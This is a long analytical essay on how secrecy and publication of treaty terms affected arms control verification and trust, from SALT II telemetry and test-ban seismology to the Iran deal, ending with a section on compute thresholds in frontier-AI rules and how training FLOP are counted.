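The model covers what a rival learns from inspections and does not include the public. A rival learns nothing when an agreed rule is published, because it helped to write the rule. Publishing what inspectors found could help a third state, which is one reason New START restricted the release of site diagrams. The hardest information to handle is what a government wants to tell its citizens but not its rival, such as how well it can monitor a treaty.

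### The missile signals in SALT II

The United States learned what Soviet missiles could do by listening to the telemetry from their test flights. It wanted SALT II to stop the Soviet Union from encoding these signals, but naming the measurements it needed would reveal which ones it could intercept and use. According to *Two Sticking Points of SALT*, an article in the CIA's files, the matter was so sensitive that negotiators under three presidents worked under special restrictions for years.

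A complete ban on encoding would have solved this problem, since it would not single out any signal. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* records that a White House committee decided to seek one in the summer of 1977. CIA director Stansfield Turner reserved judgement on whether to propose it to Moscow yet. He later became a leading advocate of the ban, and reportedly warned the White House that without it he would have to tell the Senate how hard the treaty was to verify.

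Moscow refused a complete ban on encoding telemetry, the data transmitted during missile tests. In July 1978 it used a complex code to hide data from tests over the Pacific, and Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* called encoding perhaps the most difficult issue left. Soviet negotiators had claimed that telemetry was irrelevant to verification. On 22 December, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance reported that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had still not expressly withdrawn this claim (*Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*, 1978).

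The next day Vance gave Gromyko an example instead of a list. He said that encoding of the kind used on 29 July would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. Gromyko did not contradict him, according to *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (Vance, 1978). Vance had let Moscow know that the Americans objected to one test without revealing which signals they had missed, but Gromyko's silence was a weak basis for a rule.

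*Cryptology Goes Public* (Kahn, 1979) quotes the resulting clause. It banned the deliberate denial of telemetry, including by encryption, "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty", and left any other encoding legal.

Each side therefore had to judge whether its own codes hindered the other's monitoring, without knowing how that monitoring worked. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* (Robinson, 1979) reports that a Soviet missile test used about 50 channels of data. Soviet negotiators argued that they could encode data on accuracy, which the treaty did not limit. An American official worried that they might also encode data on fuel flow, which would make it hard to calculate a missile's range and weight. But if the United States complained about a particular channel, it would confirm that it relied on that channel.

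In *Engineer Memoirs*, a member of the American delegation who opposed the treaty described a "Catch 22" in which the Soviet side promised not to encode information relevant to the treaty's provisions, then kept out the provisions the Americans wanted.

The disputes began before the two sides signed SALT II. *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals* reported that Moscow had encoded signals from another missile, the SS-18, in December 1978, the month of Vance's talks with Gromyko. The U.S. Government (1985) repeated an earlier finding that Soviet encoding violated the treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that President Reagan gave encoding as one of his reasons for abandoning the treaty's limits in 1986. But an article in the Los Angeles Times (1986) said that most arms control experts disputed the administration's findings on encoding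 and two other alleged violations. The public could read the clause but could not tell whether a code had impeded verification without knowing what American intelligence needed.

START I largely replaced this test with a simpler rule that banned most encoding and required each side to hand over recordings of its telemetry after a flight. Before the parties signed the treaty, the White House staff asked the intelligence agencies which signal characteristics they would want a treaty to specify. The agency that runs American spy satellites recommended that the Soviet Union at least keep its existing practices on signal power and other characteristics (National Reconnaissance Office's *Telemetry Signal Parameters* (1990)). Asking a rival to change nothing, like asking it to encode nothing, reveals less than giving it a list of required signal characteristics.

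Some evidence suggests that knowing how the Americans monitored tests helped the Soviet Union evade that monitoring. An American weapons expert told Robinson that Moscow had been developing a capsule to return data by parachute ever since it learned how much the United States depended on intercepting signals. The expert was anonymous, and the article appeared when opponents of SALT II were looking for reasons to reject it. If the account is right, the damage came from exposing a monitoring method, and Moscow could have built the capsule without reading any treaty.

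The American government also revealed some of its capabilities on purpose. In early 1979 it lost its listening posts in Iran, and senators doubted that it could still monitor Soviet tests. To reassure them, the Carter administration released secret data that April showing that it had tracked an SS-18 flight from Central Asia to the Kamchatka Peninsula without those posts (NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. bid to ease S.A.L.T. fears*). The release unavoidably revealed this capability to Moscow as well.

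### Measuring an explosion

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests of nuclear weapons to 150 kilotons. Everyone knew the limit, but the treaty did not say how one side should estimate the size of the other's explosions from a distance. The United States relied on seismometers and a conversion of this form:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

The value of *a* depends on geology. Hot rock in the upper mantle beneath the Nevada test site absorbs much of the energy from an explosion. The rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so an explosion of the same size there produces a stronger signal abroad. Scientists who applied the Nevada conversion without a large enough correction would overestimate the size of Soviet tests.

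Small errors matter because the scale is logarithmic. If b is 0.75, a correction that falls short by 0.1 magnitude units makes a legal 150-kiloton test look like one of about 204 kilotons. A shortfall of 0.3 makes it look like one of about 377 kilotons.

In the early 1980s seismologists outside the intelligence agencies, including Lynn Sykes of Columbia University and Jack Evernden of the US Geological Survey, argued that the official estimates were too high and that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. In December 1985 the administration nevertheless told Congress that Moscow had "probably" exceeded the limit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires*. A few months later the CIA changed its method, which reduced its estimates by about a fifth. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the seismic evidence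 was consistent with Soviet compliance.

Keeping the official calculations secret probably did more to shield the error from American critics than to deny Moscow useful information. Soviet officials knew the true size of their own tests, and seismologists around the world published the magnitudes, so the officials could work out how far an American accusation was from the truth. A Soviet cheat who knew the exact conversion might have learned how large a test Washington would overlook, but this risk was small because the conversion made legal tests look illegal.

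The treaty's protocol offered a better remedy by requiring the parties to tell each other about the geology of their test sites and the size of selected past explosions, which would have allowed each to calibrate its conversion. But they did not have to exchange the data until they had ratified the treaty, and the United States delayed ratification partly because it doubted it could verify the limit.

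The two governments got past this circular problem with a Joint Verification Experiment in 1988. On 17 August a Soviet team measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September an American team measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk. Both explosions were supposed to be between 100 and 150 kilotons. The teams took readings close to the explosions, using the cable method that Washington preferred among others, and scientists could compare these readings with seismic records from farther away. This gave both sides direct measurements to check the conversion against, though two explosions could not settle every question about it. In 1990 the governments agreed on new verification rules, including rights to measure large tests on site, and the treaty finally entered into force that December.

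### Cruisers built to the limit

Weapon designers can still treat a published limit as a target. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to eight inches. Most existing cruisers were much smaller. Over the next decade Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy built ships at or near both limits, because each expected the others to do the same.

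The treaty defined a ship's tonnage as its weight when ready for sea, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Designers trimmed hulls and armour to keep this weight within the limit, but some navies exceeded it. Japan's Myōkō class weighed nearly 11,000 tons, and Italy's Zara class more than 11,000. In 1936, an explosion forced one of the Italian ships, the Gorizia, into Gibraltar for repairs, where the British measured it and found that it was too heavy.

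Britain had not expected to catch small violations. Coe and Vaynman quote officials who were confident that spies and newspapers would reveal a new battleship, since it took years to build, usually in the open. In 1932 the Admiralty accepted that a navy might add a little tonnage in secret, but thought a large excess would be easy to spot. This was a reasonable judgement about total fleets, but an extra thousand tons on a single cruiser could mean considerably thicker armour.

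Keeping the 10,000-ton figure from the public would not have prevented any of this. The navies had to know the limit in order to obey it, and the ones that cheated already knew nobody could weigh their ships. A more complicated limit would not necessarily have worked better. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 put a separate cap on cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches. Japan then built the Mogami class, whose ships each had fifteen guns of exactly 6.1 inches, and replaced them with eight-inch guns after leaving the treaty system.

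Developers could have a similar reason to plan training runs near a compute limit. In both cases the limit creates the incentive, and how far a party can exceed it depends on how well inspectors can measure. A published limit therefore differs from an announced inspection rate, which can deter cheating because the inspected party knows it.

### What the weaker side risks

Chinese officials and scholars have long argued that openness about nuclear forces favours the stronger side. A country with a small arsenal depends on its rival's uncertainty about where its missiles are and how many would survive an attack. China has therefore preferred to be open about its intentions, above all its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and to keep most details of its forces secret.

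The argument has a respectable history. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which American and Soviet aircraft could photograph each other's territory and the two countries would exchange blueprints of their military establishments. Krass notes that the United States already had enough weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces, but lacked accurate information about where to aim them. The proposal was more than a trick, because Eisenhower's government sincerely feared a surprise attack, but it would also have given American war planners the information they most lacked. Krass thought such an arrangement could endanger the weaker party.

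Strong countries also make the argument when they feel vulnerable. According to Coe and Vaynman, Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces between the wars partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", and that France would stop trusting British promises of protection. American officials feared that inspections would show Japan how weak the Philippines' defences were.

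James Acton (2012), in *Transparency and Strategic Stability*, criticised the assumption that greater openness automatically brings greater security. He asked whether disclosure would undermine deterrence, for instance by setting off an arms build-up or making nuclear use more likely. By that standard, whether openness improves security depends on what a country discloses and what its rival believed before.

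Suppose a country hides 20 mobile missiles among 400 shelters, and its rival has 200 warheads to fire at them. If the rival aims one perfectly reliable warhead at each of 200 shelters, it will destroy ten missiles on average, leaving ten to strike back. Publishing the missiles' locations would be dangerous because the rival would then need only 20 such warheads to destroy them all.

Publishing only the total leaves the missiles just as hard to find. If the rival had overestimated the total at 60 and was building more weapons in response, the true figure could slow the build-up. But the rival would also learn to expect ten missiles to survive an attack rather than 30, which might make attacking look less reckless in a crisis.

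Secrecy also has different effects in open and closed societies. In *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dewey (1987) argued that Moscow could follow American compliance through newspapers and congressional hearings, while Washington had no comparable sources on the Soviet Union. Dewey favored stricter verification, but the point still complicates the weaker-party argument, because a closed country that refuses inspections may be protecting a vulnerable force or keeping an advantage that its rival cannot match.

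The case for Chinese secrecy should weaken as China's arsenal grows and becomes harder to destroy. By 1985, Krass observed, the Soviet Union considered itself the military equal of the United States, and at least one writer had suggested reviving Open Skies. In 1992, after the Cold War, NATO members and former Soviet-bloc states signed an Open Skies treaty on observation flights. The case for secrecy also supports hiding missile locations more than hiding verification rules, since a published definition of a "deployed" missile would not tell anyone where China keeps its missiles.

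### Sharing evidence of cheating

A government that catches another state cheating faces what the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call a disclosure dilemma. If it publishes a satellite picture or an intercepted message, the cheat may work out how it got the evidence and close off the source, but if it says nothing, the violation continues. According to Coe and Vaynman's summary of this work, revealing a violation can also weaken other states' reasons to comply, since each may conclude that its neighbours are cheating too.

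Carnegie and Carson argue that an international body can help if it can keep secrets. A state gives its evidence in confidence to the body, which checks it and acts on it without showing everyone the original. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), they examined intelligence that governments had passed to the IAEA. After the agency improved its protection of such material, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Better secrecy may not be the only cause of these changes, because the agency also gained other powers after the 1991 Gulf War and the end of the Cold War changed many governments' nuclear plans.

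The North Korean case shows how the arrangement can work. In February 1993, in a closed session, the agency's governing board saw American satellite images of a site where North Korea appeared to have hidden nuclear waste. The images helped the agency justify its demand for a special inspection. The United States had to show its evidence to other governments but did not have to publish it. The board was persuaded, but North Korea refused the inspection and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

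The inspected state also has to trust that information flows in only one direction. In Iraq, the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting against Saddam, which gave other governments a reason to suspect future inspectors. Carnegie and Carson also acknowledge that governments with good intelligence gain influence over what an international body investigates. Russia's complaints about the IAEA's use of third-party information reflect the same concern.

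## Do unpublished terms cost an agreement public and legislative trust?

After signing an agreement, governments can still withhold their arguments about violations, negotiation notes and technical arrangements with inspectors. Many people who complain about secret terms opposed the agreement before they had heard of any. To judge the critics' claim that people distrust an agreement they cannot read in full, it therefore helps to ask what the critics thought before they learned of the secret terms, and whether disclosure changed their minds.

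### A commission that met in private

The 1972 ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, set up a Standing Consultative Commission where American and Soviet officials could raise suspected violations of the SALT I agreements. It met in Geneva at least twice a year. Its regulations were public, but one of them kept the proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to release them. Reporters learned little beyond when and where it met.

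Robert Buchheim, the serving US commissioner, and his predecessor, Sidney Graybeal, defended this rule in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Graybeal said it let the two sides clear up an ambiguous activity before outsiders called it a violation. For example, the United States complained that the Soviet Union seemed to have used an air-defence radar to track ballistic missiles, which could have been a step towards a forbidden missile defence. Soviet officials denied any breach, but the activity soon stopped. Buchheim said the Soviets would put up with the word "cheating" in a confidential meeting but not "out in the street".

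The executive branch told six congressional committees about any understandings the commission reached, so the secrecy mainly affected the public. It also put senators who wanted to defend the agreements in an awkward position. Senator Charles Percy said they had to "form a judgment and then try to convince our constituents that we are convinced".

Newspapers printed accusations that officials could only partly answer. One, in 1975, was that the Soviet Union had blinded American satellites with lasers. Government analysts concluded that the satellites had detected fires along broken gas pipelines, and officials later told the press this.

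A dispute over old missile launchers was harder to clear up because the rule was secret. SALT I required the Soviet Union to retire older launchers in exchange for any submarine launchers above a baseline of 740. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), the commission's first priority was to write procedures for these replacements. The procedures gave the Soviet Union four months to dismantle the old launchers after a new submarine began sea trials. The two governments signed them in 1974 but kept them secret at Moscow's request.

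In September 1979 the columnist Jack Anderson, citing CIA documents, wrote that the Soviet Union had gone over 740 launchers in August 1975 and lied about scrapping the old ones. Four days later, a CIA official told the senators that the Soviet Union had reported 23 launchers above 740 but had already begun dismantling 34 old ones, so it had not broken the limit. Graybeal conceded that the Soviet Union had later missed the four-month deadline for about 41 launchers. This violated the procedures, and he called it the only clear violation he knew of. Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether breaking the procedures also technically breached the agreement, and the CIA official left that question to the lawyers.

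Readers of Anderson's column could not easily have distinguished the limit from the deadline without seeing the procedures, but they could have learned about the late launchers from a public State Department report that July. The department said Moscow had caught up by June 1976, whereas Anderson said October. The committee published its hearing in November 1979, but with so many deletions that readers still could not tell which date was right.

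The July report updated one that the Carter administration had released in February 1978. Moscow objected that the first report breached the commission's privacy, but did not formally raise the matter again. Opponents of SALT were not satisfied either. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a paper in the CIA's files, accused both the Nixon and Carter administrations of misleading Congress about Soviet compliance.

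According to Krass, Congressman Les Aspin described how one official would leak evidence of a violation and another would leak evidence against it, until people distrusted the whole process. Officials also leaked evidence when they could have raised it in the commission. Peter Pringle reported in *Reagan's accusations could destroy S.A.L.T. Treaty* (1983) that the Reagan administration had given newspapers secret intelligence on two Soviet missile tests but was reluctant to raise its complaints in Geneva.

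Some of these critics wanted to end SALT whatever the commission did. The commission's secrecy still helped them, because supporters could not produce the evidence they needed to answer a leak. Graybeal suggested keeping a dispute private while officials worked on it and then considering whether to publish the result. This would have protected the talks about the radar and still let the public learn how they ended.

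### Carter admits to the satellites

The United States had photographed the Soviet Union from orbit since 1960, and Soviet officials knew it. But the American government had never officially acknowledged its satellites, so it had difficulty explaining to voters how it would verify SALT II. The Nixon administration had considered acknowledging them in 1972, and Secretary of State Vance proposed it in May 1978. The National Security Archive (2007), a research group that publishes declassified documents, found that the main reason for Vance's proposal was to persuade sceptical parts of the public that the United States could monitor Soviet compliance. President Carter acknowledged the satellites in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center on 1 October 1978.

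A paper in the files of the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites, argued that admitting to them could not win votes for the treaty because everyone involved already knew about them or assumed they existed. The paper added that the admission might force the Soviet Union or other countries to protest about something they had been able to ignore.

The disclosure was very narrow. In a memo issued three days before the speech, *Declassification of "Fact Of" Photographic Satellite Reconnaissance* (1978), the NRO told staff that every other secrecy rule still applied. They could not admit that the NRO itself existed, a fact the government did not acknowledge until 1992.

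Within two weeks the State Department was wondering whether it would have to say more to "overcome public cynicism", according to the CIA's *Reactions to the President's Acknowledgment of the Fact of Satellite Photoreconnaissance*. Officials began studying a gradual release of satellite pictures. According to a 1980 article in U.S. Naval Institute Proceedings, people had expected such pictures to be released during the Senate's debate on SALT II, but the debate never got that far.

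Carter's admission let officials talk openly about satellites. But by 1979 many senators worried more about losing the listening posts in Iran, and photographs could not replace the missile signals those posts had picked up. The Senate never voted on the treaty, so we cannot tell whether the speech won it any support.

Krass thought that Carter's disclosures were useful but could not overcome the suspicion that the government was holding back something worse. A government that releases only some of its evidence can be accused of choosing the favourable part. Pictures also need experts to explain them. President Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy recalled that when Kennedy first saw photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba in 1962, the experts' conviction persuaded him more than the pictures did. Voters looking at a released photograph would have to trust the same kind of expert.

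### The secret record of the ABM Treaty

A dispute over the ABM Treaty in the 1980s gives better evidence that secrecy can create distrust. Article V of the treaty banned the development, testing and deployment of missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Most people had understood the ban to cover any future technology. That was a problem for President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that included work on lasers and other weapons in space.

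In October 1985 the administration announced a broader reading of what the treaty allowed. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the treaty defined a missile defence system by the technology of 1972 (interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars), and that Article V therefore did not cover lasers. In a separate agreed statement, the two sides had said they would discuss limits on systems using "other physical principles" if anyone created them. Sofaer read this as restricting only deployment, which would leave the United States free to develop and test lasers in space.

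The text did not clearly support Sofaer, so the negotiating record became very important. He said it showed that Soviet negotiators had never agreed to ban the development of such weapons. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, disagreed. Most senators could not judge between them because the record was secret. The new reading also contradicted what the Nixon administration had told senators before they approved the treaty in 1972. The Reagan administration said it would keep to the old reading for the time being, but claimed the right to use the new one.

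The Senate eventually got access to the record, although Reif notes that papers were still arriving 17 months later. In March 1987 Sam Nunn, the Democratic chair of the Armed Services Committee, reported that the record did not support the broader reading.

When the Senate considered the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in May 1988, it voted 72 to 27 for a condition requiring that the treaty be interpreted according to its text and what the executive had formally told senators. The Senate had also received the negotiating record, but the Foreign Relations Committee decided that the condition had made reading it unnecessary. The committee thought senators should consult such records only when a provision seemed ambiguous or raised questions.

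Nunn generally favoured a strong defence, so it would be hard to dismiss his criticism as a pretext for attacking the Pentagon. The executive had caused the distrust by going back on its own testimony, citing papers that senators could not see. The Senate responded by making those papers matter less, without demanding that the government publish every record.

### New START's notes and numbers

Some of the Republican senators who sought New START's negotiating record in 2010 suspected that the Obama administration had privately promised Russia to restrict American missile defences. Peter Brookes made their case in the Heritage Foundation's *Obama's Odd Arms-Control Secrecy* (2010), noting that the treaty's preamble linked offensive and defensive weapons and that Russia had threatened to withdraw if the United States expanded its missile defences. He also argued that senators should receive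 this record because they had received those of the ABM and intermediate-range treaties.

Reif replied that the earlier releases had resulted from the Reagan administration's attempt to change the ABM Treaty's meaning, and that nothing similar had happened with New START. He also argued that the record would be a poor guide to any secret deal, because it contained only the American notes, which could not show what the Russians had understood, and because much of it concerned offers that the negotiators later dropped. Brookes answered that an administration with nothing to hide should let senators see the record.

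Reif thought the request was a delaying tactic, partly because six Republicans made it on 6 May, a week before the president formally sent the treaty to the Senate. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the main text had been public since the signing in April. The final vote is more informative. The Senate approved the treaty in December by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour, although the administration never handed over the full record. Richard Lugar, Bob Corker and Johnny Isakson had already supported it in committee on the evidence available. Jon Kyl, who had pressed for the record, voted against it. Withholding the record gave opponents an argument, but enough Republicans still trusted the treaty for it to pass.

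A quieter dispute concerned the data the two countries exchanged afterwards. Under START I, outsiders could obtain both countries' detailed declarations of their forces, and independent analysts used them to track compliance. Reif and Estanislau (2011) reported in *The Importance of Nuclear Transparency* that the Obama administration planned to classify all the data exchanged under New START. Officials had told Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear forces, that they might release some very general numbers after six months, if at all.

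The State Department published both countries' totals that June and later gave more detail about American forces. It did not publish an equivalent breakdown for Russia, because the treaty required Russian consent. Analysts outside government could see whether Russia's declared totals were below the limits, but could no longer check those totals against Russia's own declarations for each base.

Here the complaint came from people who supported the treaty. A few months earlier, Reif had argued against releasing the negotiating record, which is consistent with wanting the data published. Old drafts show what governments once considered doing, while the data help outsiders judge whether governments are keeping their promises.

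### Parchin and the joint commission

When Iran completed its nuclear agreement with six world powers on 14 July 2015, it also agreed with the IAEA on how to settle questions about its past weapons work. Two parts of that plan were confidential. One set out how the agency would investigate Parchin, a military site where it suspected Iran had tested explosives for a nuclear weapon.

Senator Tom Cotton and Congressman Mike Pompeo, both Republicans, learned of the two documents from IAEA officials in Vienna that month. The Obama administration said it did not have copies. The agency normally keeps such arrangements confidential and had only briefed American officials on the contents of these two.

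In August the Associated Press published what it described as a draft of the Parchin arrangement, under which Iran itself would supply photographs, video and samples from the site. Critics saw this as letting a suspect investigate his own crime. The agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, said they had misrepresented the plan, but he could not publish it to show how. In September Iranian technicians took samples while the agency monitored them, and Amano then visited the building.

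In December the agency reported that the evidence did not support Iran's claim to have used the building for storing chemicals, and that Iran's earlier construction work at the site had seriously damaged the agency's ability to investigate. Inspectors could therefore learn something from the arrangement, but outsiders could not tell how much the inspectors had conceded in return.

The secrecy did some political harm. On 10 September the House of Representatives voted 245 to 186 that Obama had not met his legal duty to give Congress the whole agreement, because the two documents were missing. But in March Cotton had already organised an open letter in which 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders that a future president could revoke any deal. Chuck Schumer, the most prominent Democrat to oppose the agreement, objected to several published terms, including a delay of up to 24 days before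 inspectors could enter a suspicious site. Most opponents would probably have voted the same way if the IAEA had published the Parchin arrangement.

The next dispute was over a counting rule. The agreement limited Iran to 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, but the parties had to decide whether to count small amounts that Iran could not practically recover. They settled such questions in a joint commission whose work was confidential. In September 2016 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, reported that the commission had secretly exempted some material and equipment from the limits. The State Department denied that the parties had loosened the limits.

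Jim Walsh, a security researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is quoted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Jim Walsh Quoted in Foreign Policy Magazine on Iran Deal* (2016) as saying, "Every nuclear agreement has had confidential annexes." He cited Libya's 2003 agreement to give up its nuclear weapons programme, whose text has never been made public. This shows that secret terms are common, though they may still do harm.

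On 23 December 2016 the IAEA published the commission's decisions at the parties' request. They confirmed that the commission had excluded uranium in certain kinds of waste from the 300-kilogram limit. As the main agreement allowed, it had also let Iran keep some shielded rooms for handling radioactive material that were larger than the usual limit. These were defensible technical decisions, and the parties could have published them in January 2016, when the main limits took effect. By waiting until after a leak, they made the decisions look like concessions they had wanted to hide.

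Publication did not win over opponents of the Iran nuclear agreement. When President Trump withdrew from it in May 2018, he complained mainly about things that had been public from the start, such as the dates when some limits would expire and the lack of any limit on Iran's missiles.

Iran and the IAEA made another unpublished arrangement in Cairo on 9 September 2025. It set out practical steps for resuming inspections, after Iran had suspended cooperation when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that June. The two sides soon described it differently, as the American and Iranian governments had done with the Lausanne framework in 2015. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said it covered all of Iran's nuclear facilities, including those that had been bombed. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said it gave inspectors no immediate access beyond the Bushehr power station.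 Without the text, outsiders could not tell whether the two men understood the terms differently or were emphasising different clauses.

The arrangement lasted less than three months. Araghchi had warned that it would end if the UN sanctions on Iran returned, which they did in late September. On 20 November the IAEA's board demanded that Iran account for its enriched uranium, and Iran formally ended the arrangement the same day. Secrecy may have added to the mistrust, but the sanctions and the bombing are enough to explain the collapse.

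### What American law requires

Congress has tried to limit such surprises by law. Under the Case–Zablocki Act, which it strengthened in 2022, the State Department must send the text of new international agreements to congressional leaders and the foreign affairs committees every month, and must generally publish the agreements within 120 days of their taking effect. The law now also covers important non-binding agreements, which governments had often been able to withhold. It makes exceptions for classified material, and its rules on non-binding agreements exclude many made by the military and intelligence agencies.

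The act would not have covered the Parchin arrangement, because the United States was not a party to it. A separate 2015 law on nuclear agreements with Iran requires the president to send Congress any such agreement within five days. It defines an agreement to include side agreements, technical understandings and related documents, whether or not they are binding. The House relied on this definition when it voted against Obama. But a president cannot hand over a document that an international agency refuses to share, and the law does not require the agency to share it.

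The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* also requires the Secretary of State, when the leaders of the congressional foreign affairs committees ask, to report on how far an arms control proposal can be verified. These reports give legislators a way to examine a verification rule before it is final, although the law does not force the government to reveal intelligence sources or methods.

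The same title requires the State Department to keep the negotiating records of arms control agreements but does not give the Senate an automatic right to read them, so the New START argument could happen again. The department must also report to Congress each year on whether countries are keeping their arms control commitments, and it publishes an unclassified version. Reports like Carter's in 1978 are now a regular requirement.

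### Surveys and experiments

Opinion polls on the Iran agreement do not suggest that publishing the main text was enough to win support. The Pew Research Center found that approval among Americans fell from 33 per cent in July 2015 to 21 per cent in September, although the text was public throughout. But both parties were campaigning hard during those weeks, and the argument about Parchin was only one part of the campaign, so the fall does not show the effect of either secrecy or publication.

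Experiments can separate these effects by telling different people different things about the same decision. Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues did this in *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), using descriptions of decisions made in schools. They found that openness could make people more willing to accept how others had reached a decision, but decision makers who met in private could usually win about as much acceptance by carefully explaining their reasons afterwards. Opening the meeting itself helped more only when participants came close to a democratic ideal of weighing each other's arguments.

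That result would favour Graybeal's approach of private discussion followed by a public account. But a school can usually explain its decisions in full, while a government defending a treaty may have to leave out the intelligence that persuaded it. Its audience may also have heard an earlier government explain a treaty one way and a later one claim, citing a secret record, that the treaty meant something else.

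## Compute thresholds for frontier AI

Many rules for frontier AI rely on a published compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a developer must notify a regulator, take extra precautions or stop. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output. They measure the computation this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication.

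Lawmakers care about what a model can do, and training compute is only a rough guide to that, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. More compute has also generally produced more capable models. Because the largest training runs need thousands of expensive chips, a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, used compute limits as a stand-in because they thought AI safety was too poorly understood to support a better rule. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, caution that a limit may not address the danger that led governments to adopt it, even if everyone demonstrably obeys it.

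### Thresholds in force and proposed

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Training computation (FLOP) | Other test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | More than 10^25 | The European Commission can add models below the line |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 | Heavier duties for companies with revenue above $500 million |
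| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, due to take effect in January 2027 | More than 10^26 | Company revenue |
| Anthropic's 2026 proposal | Proposal | 10^25 | Company revenue or spending |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | Proposal by researchers | Ban above 10^24, monitoring above 10^22 | Limit on unmonitored groups of chips |

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The model's provider must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. The Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, and can do so without a new law.

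The Commission has been under pressure to use its power to revise the threshold. France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission included a review among its 2026 priorities (LexisNexis (2026), in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). In April, it had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments published in July, delayed other parts of the law, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists no change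 to the threshold.

The American figure of 10^26 comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. California then put the same number into law, and from 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definition. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with additional tests based on training cost. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Anthropic's proposal would set a lower compute threshold than either state but exempt companies that earn or spend less than a set amount.

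*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes by far the strictest limits. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring above 10^22, and separately cap further training of existing models at 10^23. The drafters call these numbers their best guesses. They kept them in the main text to make the proposal concrete, but they expect that a real treaty might leave such details to other documents, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with inspections.

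### What counts as training

The usual estimate for a language model is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. As the model processes each token, every parameter takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above that threshold. Both totals are far below the American threshold but far above the limit in the draft treaty, which would allow a new model of this size only about 1.7 trillion tokens.

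The formula covers only one training run. Developers also fine-tune models on selected examples, train them on synthetic data written by other models, and use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and a program rewards good results. A developer near the threshold needs to know which of these activities count to tell whether the law applies.

In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on which computing counts toward a model's total. Providers should generally count all the computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, including later training. They must also count the computing used to generate synthetic data, even data they throw away, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the computing used to generate all 100.

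Suppose the developer of the 15-trillion-token model used another model of the same size to generate 10 trillion tokens, then kept 1 trillion of them for the training set. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, because the developer is not adjusting the parameters.

| Activity | Extra FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First training run | – | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.6 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
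| Writing the synthetic data it kept | 0.2 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^24 |
| Writing the synthetic data it discarded | 1.8 × 10^24 | 11.6 × 10^24 |

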